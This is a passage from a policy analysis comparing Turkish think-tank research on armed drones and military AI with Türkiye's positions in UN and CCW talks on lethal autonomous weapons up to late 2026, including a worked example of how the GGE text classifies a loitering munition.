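To study loitering munitions, Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir look at Azerbaijan's clashes with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when Azerbaijan used the Israeli Harop. The Harop can circle for six hours, while the first Alpagu could fly for ten minutes and reach targets 5 kilometres away. They conclude that loitering munitions suit targets that soon move on, because the same machine watches and strikes, and that these weapons can also help where civilians are nearby.

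They do not report how many Harops Azerbaijan launched, how many hit, or what other weapons were firing at the same positions. Press reports confirmed that Azerbaijan had used the Harop, but that does not show it was decisive. Still, the advice to take loitering munitions seriously has proved sound, since both sides in Ukraine have come to rely on them.

### EDAM's recommendations and what came of them

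The report recommends a national AI strategy and, for the armed forces, a robotic warfare strategy covering land and sea vehicles as well as aircraft. It also proposes a research centre, perhaps at the National Defence University, where engineers would work with specialists in war studies, neuroscience and evolutionary biology. Biology is relevant because swarm designers borrow from ants and birds. The centre would run war games and have a branch for law and military ethics. The report also recommends that industry prioritise loitering munitions and stop thinking of them as equipment for special forces.

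*Why Turkey needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Şahbaz, 2019) took up the call for a national AI strategy on EDAM's blog, and the government later adopted one for 2021–2025. A later action plan, summarised in ETO AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024), deals with talent, vocational training, data and regulation. In June 2026 President Erdoğan launched a new plan for 2026–2030. According to TÜRKSAM's *Türkiye Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), he called digital capacity a critical multiplier of military and political power, which is much closer to EDAM's reasoning. EDAM may have had some influence, but China and other countries had already published AI strategies, and the government could have got the idea from them.

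Loitering munitions have also advanced a long way. Baykar introduced the jet-powered Kemankeş in 2023, and Kasapoğlu and Özkaraşahin give its successor a range of more than 200 kilometres. The same brief cites the AI strategy and the SSB's plan for 2023–2027, but mentions neither a robotic warfare strategy nor a research centre with an ethics branch. Kasapoğlu had proposed both, so he had reason to mention them if they existed. This is weak evidence that the advice on building weapons fared better than the advice on studying their legal limits.

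In their report, Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir complain that Türkiye makes combat-proven drones while its think tanks "are not structured to influence, let alone shaping" the world debate on autonomous systems. They say the United States leads in both the machines and the concepts used to discuss them. Their report is an example of the problem, since it takes its definitions of autonomy from the Pentagon and American research institutes. They urge Türkiye to join the debate on regulation but don't suggest what it should argue. Kasapoğlu later moved to American think tanks.

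### SETA's experts on Syria, Karabakh and Ukraine

*Unpacking the Debate on Turkish Drones* (Düz, 2021), a SETA report, is based on interviews with twelve experts, two of them from SETA. The report is dated 2021 but covers events up to spring 2022, including the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Düz does not explain how she chose the experts, and some of her questions assume a favourable answer, such as how Turkish drones have "served Ankara's geopolitical interests". One interviewee is the chief editor of Savunma SanayiST, a defence news site cited in many of the report's footnotes on exports.

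She concludes that Turkish drones proved advanced air defences "archaic" in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Her interviewees are more careful, and their explanations are the best part of the report. Feridun Taşdan, a professor at Western Illinois University, describes how Türkiye fought Syrian government forces in Idlib in 2020. Turkish aircraft and ground stations located the Syrian radars, jammers blinded them, and drones then attacked. He thinks it would have been very risky for the drones to operate alone. Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich says that drones of this class are vulnerable to air defences, and that some buyers may want Turkish tactics and jammers along with the aircraft. The Atlantic Council's *Techno Geopolitics and the Turkish Way of Drone Warfare* (2022) also credits new ways of using drones, and warns that drones are not "magical wands".

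The Azerbaijani expert Agil Rustamzade tells Düz that drone strikes in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war destroyed 63 per cent of all Armenian military equipment. Düz notes that the figure rests on estimated data. It also comes from a citizen of the winning side, and there is no account of how he separated drone strikes from artillery fire directed by drones. Düz warns that the war deluded many people into thinking a war could be won from the air.

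Her treatment of Ukraine is better, because she looks for other explanations. Russian columns drove beyond the cover of their air defences, units coordinated badly, and commanders may have held back jamming for fear of disrupting their own radios. If so, the TB2's success depended heavily on Russian mistakes and should have faded once Russia corrected them. It did fade, and within about a year TB2s had practically disappeared from the front, so air defences were evidently not archaic.

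Düz treats autonomous weapons as a trend to which Türkiye must adapt. Felix Woessner, a defence analyst in Berlin, tells her that whoever acts faster will dominate the battlefield, that Russia and China are developing fully autonomous weapons, and that other countries will have to adjust. Nobody in the report discusses how much control a person should keep. Düz writes that the UN panel "speculated" about an autonomous attack by the Kargu-2 in Libya, and she reports STM's denial that the drone is capable of one. She does not challenge this denial, although it goes further than the ones about how soldiers used the weapon and conflicts with STM's own advertising of autonomous engagement.

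### From battlefields to a trade fair

By 2026 SETA had shifted its main focus from what drones did in war to how Türkiye builds and sells them. In *SAHA EXPO 2026*, Düz (2026) studies an Istanbul arms fair held that May, which drew more than 1,700 companies and produced about $8 billion in export contracts in its first three days. She argues that the Turkish industry has moved from prototypes to mass production, and from single weapons to an "ecosystem" with five layers: large platforms, sensors, munitions, components, and the network of production, exports and partnerships.

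The point about components is persuasive. A drone with a foreign engine or camera depends on a foreign government's permission, as Türkiye learned when Canada stopped supplying cameras for the TB2 over the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. But a fair is poor evidence of mass production, because companies go there to sell and a contract is only a promise to deliver. The $8 billion figure also comes from a social media post by Haluk Bayraktar, the head of Baykar. Deliveries and monthly output would be better measures. Crisis Group reports Baykar's statement that it had built over 500 TB2s by the end of 2023, which does count drones built but also comes from the company.

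The weapons that Düz describes are more autonomous than those of 2018. Baykar showed cheap, expendable attack drones, including the K2, which use AI and can navigate without satellites, so jamming affects them less. STM showed a larger, longer-range Alpagu. The contracts included a swarm of kamikaze drones from the state-linked company Havelsan, whose Barkan 3 ground robot can carry weapons for fire support and anti-tank attacks. For Düz, the attractions of the new attack drones include their low cost and their ability to strike in dangerous areas without sending soldiers there. The study does not discuss IHL or who approves an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator, whereas EDAM had asked for an ethics branch eight years earlier.

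### AI as state power, and the promise of fewer errors

SETA also publishes opinion pieces, which carry less weight than its reports. In one, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues that the Turkish Presidency's programme for 2026 treats AI as a core part of the state's capacity, whereas earlier policy treated it as a tool for modernising particular sectors. She draws her evidence from the programme itself and writes about the autonomy of the state, not of weapons. A later commentary, SETA's *Türkiye's AI Strategy and the Coming Technological Order*, calls the plan for 2026–2030 a "positional declaration" in a contest over who can act independently in a crisis. This extends the latecomer argument from drones to AI in general, where it may be harder to apply because a small company can build a good drone, but the leading AI models need enormous amounts of computing power.

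Emre Çıtak, an outside author who teaches at Hitit University, deals with lethal autonomy more directly in SETA's journal *Insight Turkey*. *From Operator’s to AI’s Control* (2025) discusses "killer drones" with AI, using the war in Ukraine as its case. Çıtak writes that people expect these drones to make fewer errors than operator-controlled ones in identifying, tracking and hitting targets. He also considers the pressure they put on an enemy and the countermeasures they may provoke.

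If the claim about errors were true, it would be the best humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons, but it is hard to prove from the war in Ukraine. A fair test would give operators and software the same scenes, with the same smoke, camouflage and jamming, and would count wrongly chosen targets separately from missed ones. An average error rate can hide the difference between overlooking a tank and attacking an ambulance. Software might well recognise tanks better than a tired operator and still be worse at noticing that a soldier is trying to surrender.

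### Failed strikes and civilian harm

Crisis Group finds the record of drone use "littered with strikes gone awry", such as errant American strikes in the war on terror, although supporters think drones allow more precise attacks than ground operations do. In 2022 international media reported that Ethiopian government forces had used Turkish drones against civilians in the war with Tigrayan rebels. The Ethiopian and Turkish governments denied it, but a Turkish official told Crisis Group that Ankara had briefly suspended drone exports to Ethiopia after American criticism. In December 2023 a Nigerian drone killed at least 85 civilians at a religious gathering. Some reports described the drone as Turkish, but nobody had verified this.

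These cases show that buyers can do terrible harm with armed drones. They do not show how often Turkish drones hit civilians, because Crisis Group, like the Turkish institutes, has no figure for the total number of strikes. Its commentary also covers exports and does not examine Olive Branch, so it neither confirms nor refutes EDAM's account of careful targeting in Afrin.

SETA's closest response came earlier. Düz writes that Türkiye is "committed to international humanitarian law" and that it weighs the risk of misuse and unintended harm before exporting, but she cites no refused sale or contract clause as evidence. She wants clear international export controls, provided they do not harm the industry. She does not discuss the Ethiopian allegations. Her study of the 2026 fair treats exports as a success and does not discuss civilian harm.

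Turkish officials told Crisis Group that the defence ministry reviews sales with the foreign ministry and the SSB, and that contracts forbid buyers to target civilians. Some Western experts described the policy to Crisis Group as "no-questions-asked". Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts while the contracts stay secret. That is a good reason to accept the advice of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that Türkiye should be more open about its drone sales and adopt a code of conduct for them.

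Crisis Group also worries that governments fight more readily when they risk fewer soldiers, a concern STM ThinkTech had reported about autonomous weapons. Some Turkish officials answered that drones help weaker states deter stronger ones, which may be true in particular cases. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir had already asked in 2018 whether leaders would become more willing to fight if no grieving families waited at home. They left the question open, but elsewhere in their report they write that protecting soldiers from capture helps sustain public support for military campaigns. They count saving Turkish lives as the great benefit of drones, but it could also make the next operation easier to order.

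## How the research compares with Türkiye's official position

The institutes mostly do not say how much human control over weapons the law should require. Türkiye's diplomats have to address the question because other states ask them to agree to proposed texts. Since 2023, they have argued that existing law is enough. They also want people to keep control of military AI, but they have become more guarded about what that means as the texts have come closer to imposing duties.

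### From the 2023 abstention to the submission on military AI

On 1 November 2023 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the Assembly's first resolution on LAWS by 164 votes to 5. Türkiye was one of eight states that abstained, along with China, Iran and Israel, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russia and India voted against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on LAWS from states, international organisations, civil society, scientists and industry, and to write a report, but it did not ban anything.

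Türkiye explained that states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, which left "question marks" over the way forward, and that international law, including IHL, should be sufficient. The objection about definitions is odd, because the resolution asked states for their views, which is a good way to find out where their definitions differ. The argument from existing law is more substantial, and Türkiye has kept to it. The UN report that came out of the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), reproduces the replies that arrived by 25 May 2024. None is from Türkiye, though the UN planned to post late replies on a website.

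That November, Türkiye submitted its *Working Paper* (2024) to the annual CCW meeting. Only one of the seven paragraphs deals with LAWS. In it Türkiye calls the CCW "the right forum" and mentions a regional workshop it had hosted in Istanbul in May for REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI. The participants came from south-eastern Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. Both forums suit a state that wants to take part without accepting new obligations, because the CCW decides by consensus and REAIM's texts are not binding. There is also a respectable reason to prefer the CCW, which is that Russia, China and the United States take part in it, and a treaty without them would not cover many of the weapons.

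Much of the paper is about Gaza. Türkiye urges states to stop arms transfers to Israel wherever there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the weapons may be used in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. This standard is demanding because it requires only suspicion. A similar test for Turkish drones would oblige Ankara to halt sales once it had credible reports of misuse. Ankara came close to this when it briefly suspended drone exports to Ethiopia, but it did so after American criticism.

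Türkiye gave its fullest account of military AI in 2025, in its *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*. The benefits it lists include early warning of terrorist attacks, better logistics, protection against cyberattacks, virtual reality training and prediction of equipment failures. Türkiye also expects more precise targeting to reduce civilian casualties but gives no evidence, though this claim needs it most. The dangers it lists include bias, design flaws, sharper competition between states, faked videos, theft of military data and the use of AI by terrorists. Türkiye wants human control, judgment, oversight and accountability to "remain central" to decisions.

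Türkiye's most concrete idea is to consider "registration systems for transparent tracing of decision-making processes", but it does not describe such a register. If a munition hit a bus, investigators would want the original order, the type of target and the area that the operator entered, the sensor images, the software version, and a record of whether anyone could still have aborted the attack. With these records, they could tell whether the operator had authorised far too large an area or the program had mistaken the bus for an army truck. Without them, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer could each blame the others. The register would be much less useful if only the army that fired the munition could read it, and Türkiye does not say who should have access.

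Later that year, Türkiye (2025) told the First Committee that it was committed to "ethical safeguards, meaningful human control" and compliance with the law. Campaigners for a treaty also demand "meaningful human control", but some states have told the Secretary-General that the concept is not useful. Türkiye also called the Arms Trade Treaty a key instrument for responsible transfers, without claiming to be a party to it, and described its own export controls as robust.

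### The statement of September 2026

The GGE ended its three-year mandate in the first week of September 2026 with a set of "elements of an instrument" that leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. It no longer refers to ethics, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In a working paper that August, ICRC (2026) had supported a draft requirement for those last four qualities as part of implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

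Türkiye put its understanding of the text on record on 4 September, hours before the group adopted it. The statement appears in a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Türkiye also asked the organisers to publish it in writing, and a Turkish working paper listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, may be the written version.

Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither created new obligations nor altered existing ones. Few delegations would have disagreed. France and Portugal had also stressed the day before that the group was not negotiating a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But Türkiye applied the same reasoning to the word "must", which it read as restating duties a particular state already has. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch,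 had just deleted another paragraph over a similar problem. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing law.

Türkiye said that each state should carry out the legal reviews in the GGE text according to its own obligations. This has practical effects because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty protecting victims of wars between states, which obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Under its reading, Türkiye does not accept that duty through the GGE text.

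Türkiye also refused to acknowledge that the text reflects customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as law and can bind a state that never signed the relevant treaty. Without that reservation, another government could later cite Türkiye's agreement as evidence that it had accepted a rule. As a result, the same "must" can require different things of different states. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that Austria warned a few days later against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", without naming Türkiye.

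On human control, Türkiye said that the text set no standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This position has some merit, since nobody controls an artillery shell after it is fired. Another delegation, in a separate United Nations transcript, objected that constant control would contradict the notion of autonomy. But there are many options between steering a weapon all the way and giving up control at launch. An operator could keep the ability to abort an attack, or the weapon could break it off when it loses contact. Some states had told the Secretary-General that human control includes the ability to interrupt or deactivate a system. Türkiye rejected the strictest standard without proposing a minimum, which leaves little content in the "meaningful human control" it had endorsed a year earlier.

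Türkiye then restated its "consistent position" that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. This puts it in the minority, as Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In the same statement Türkiye called the elements a "solid basis" for future work, so it evidently wants that work to end in a non-binding document.

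Türkiye's last reservation was that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This benefits STM and its competitors. It also has a security purpose, since an enemy with the training data could learn how to deceive the recognition software. However, a foreign army needs more than marketing material to check whether a Turkish munition is lawful. Türkiye could offer buyers test results and independent trials without revealing any code, but its statement does not mention this.

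### A loitering munition under paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the GGE text characterises LAWS. In the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon that finds and attacks targets without an operator's intervention counted as a LAWS even if an operator had set the target parameters. The September version kept this approach but added an exclusion for a "specific group of targets". The chair explained how to read it just before Türkiye spoke.

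Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition into a valley with orders to attack any self-propelled gun it finds there within 20 minutes. The software detects three, picks one and dives. On the chair's reading, this munition is a LAWS, because the operator chose only the class of target, and the munition identified the objects in that class and selected which one to hit. It would still be a LAWS if the manufacturer had designed it mainly for steering by video, because the classification depends on what a system can do. The group had declined to adopt wording about a system's purpose or primary function.

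If the operator sees a battery of four guns on the video feed and orders the munition to attack it, the software still picks the gun, but a person has determined the group, so the exclusion applies. The classification is less clear for a munition that can work in both ways. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it is always a LAWS, while the exclusion seems to depend on what the operator did in a particular attack. This is a serious gap because many loitering munitions offer more than one mode.

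Several delegations disliked the exclusion for another reason. According to a United Nations transcript from earlier that week, Ireland called it a loophole because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. In the example, the battery may have driven off after 15 minutes and an ambulance may have stopped in its place. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh and Panama preferred the phrase "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every target in the group. South Korea would accept the chair's wording if delegations shared an understanding of it, and the chair kept that wording.

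Türkiye did not dispute that the munition in the valley would be a LAWS. It treats paragraph 25 as descriptive, so the label would not by itself make an attack unlawful. Its main claim is that paragraph 36(d), one of the provisions on the human role, does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, that stay within "mission parameters" a person has authorised beforehand.

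A type of target, a valley and a limit of 20 minutes look much like mission parameters. On a broad reading of Türkiye's position, the munition may choose and destroy a gun that no person has seen, provided the attack complies with IHL. The commander would still need good grounds to expect that the software could tell a gun from a tractor and that any harm to civilians would not be excessive. But Türkiye's two examples, flying and self-protection, are much less serious than deciding what to destroy. On a narrow reading, Türkiye was defending only functions of that kind, and a person would still have to approve the target. The word "including" favours the broad reading. If nobody approved the individual strikes by the Kargu swarm near İzmir that May, a similar attack in war would fit Türkiye's position only on the broad reading.

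### The Review Conference

In November 2026 the CCW's members met to decide what to do with the elements. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open, and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but the change in wording supports his view that the treaty's opponents won.

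Haberler's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için iki yıllık hukuki metin süreci başlatıldı* (2026) gave Turkish readers a more hopeful account, reporting that the 128 parties had agreed to start two years of work on an international legal text. The timetable is correct, but "legal text" suggests more than the states promised.

The result is close to what Türkiye had asked for in September. The work stays in the CCW, every member keeps a veto, and no state has agreed to be bound. Ankara's success is incomplete, because the instrument could still become a binding protocol. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention Türkiye. But the decisive bargaining took place behind closed doors, and under a consensus rule a state that shares Russia's objection can stay silent while Russia takes the blame. Türkiye may have done this, or it may have been ready to accept a stronger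 text.

### Where the institutes and the state agree

The table compares Türkiye's statements with the institutes' main studies of drones and military AI. An institute may have taken a position elsewhere.

| Subject | Türkiye | STM ThinkTech | EDAM | SETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of military AI | Early warning, better logistics, more precise targeting | A "force multiplier" that speeds up decisions | Fewer Turkish casualties, less delay | Low cost, strikes without risk to soldiers |
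| Human control | Should remain central, but need not be constant or direct | AI should be traceable and controllable; no minimum for weapons | Sorts weapons by the human role; no required level | No statement found |
| Binding treaty | Opposed | Called for a "common understanding" in 2018 and 2020; no statement found on a treaty | Sees problems of enforcement; takes no position | No statement found |
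| Exports | Supports the Arms Trade Treaty; calls its own controls robust | No statement found on export rules | Mentions exports only as a problem in enforcing a ban | Wants clear international controls that do not harm the industry |
| Armed groups | AI can help track them, but they could also exploit it | Armed robots could reach the black market | Studies drones as a weapon against them | Studies drones as a weapon against them |
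| Domestic industry | No limits on legitimate research; no duty to share code or data | Turkish companies started in time | Industry should give priority to loitering munitions | Arms production brings growth and exports |

The institutes and the state agree most on the benefits of the technology and the value of a Turkish arms industry. The state is much more explicit than the institutes about human control and a treaty, so the research contains little to compare with its position on either. STM ThinkTech's 2018 appeal for states and companies to reach a formal understanding need not conflict with Türkiye's opposition to a treaty, because the institute never said that the understanding should be binding, and a REAIM declaration might satisfy it. The institute also wanted AI to be traceable, which resembles Türkiye's later suggestion of registers.

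SETA is closest to the official position when it discusses exports, since both support international rules and present Turkish practice as responsible. Neither addresses the particular risks of exporting weapons that choose their own targets. Armenia, whose forces had faced Turkish drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, regretted that the revised GGE draft of 3 September did not address the transfer and diversion of such systems.

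### Agreement without proof of influence

Shared views are weak evidence that the institutes influenced the diplomats, because both watch the same wars and know the same companies. Better evidence would be a citation, a joint event or an institute's researcher on the Turkish delegation. Türkiye cites no think tank in its 2024 paper, its 2025 submission or its September 2026 statement. UNODA's page on the 2026 GGE sessions lists side events by Stop Killer Robots, UNIDIR and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, among others, but none by STM ThinkTech, EDAM or SETA. None of the three appears among the replies in the Secretary-General's 2024 report either, although the UN had invited researchers and industry to contribute. EDAM's 2018 complaint that Turkish think tanks do not shape the world debate still seems fair.

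The closest personal link is Burhanettin Duran, who moved from SETA to the foreign ministry in 2024, the year of the CCW paper, but his appointment does not show that he worked on autonomous weapons. STM ThinkTech's documented work for the state was for the SSB, which buys weapons and does not negotiate treaties. EDAM's chairman represented Türkiye at NATO, so he may have brought official thinking into the institute just as easily as he could have taken the institute's ideas to officials.

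The reservation about source code and training data protects the interests of companies such as STM more directly than anything in the three institutes' research does. A manufacturer could have asked for it, or officials could have thought of it themselves, since the state part-owns STM and its army uses the weapons. Either way, the government would not have needed a think tank to tell it what the industry wanted.
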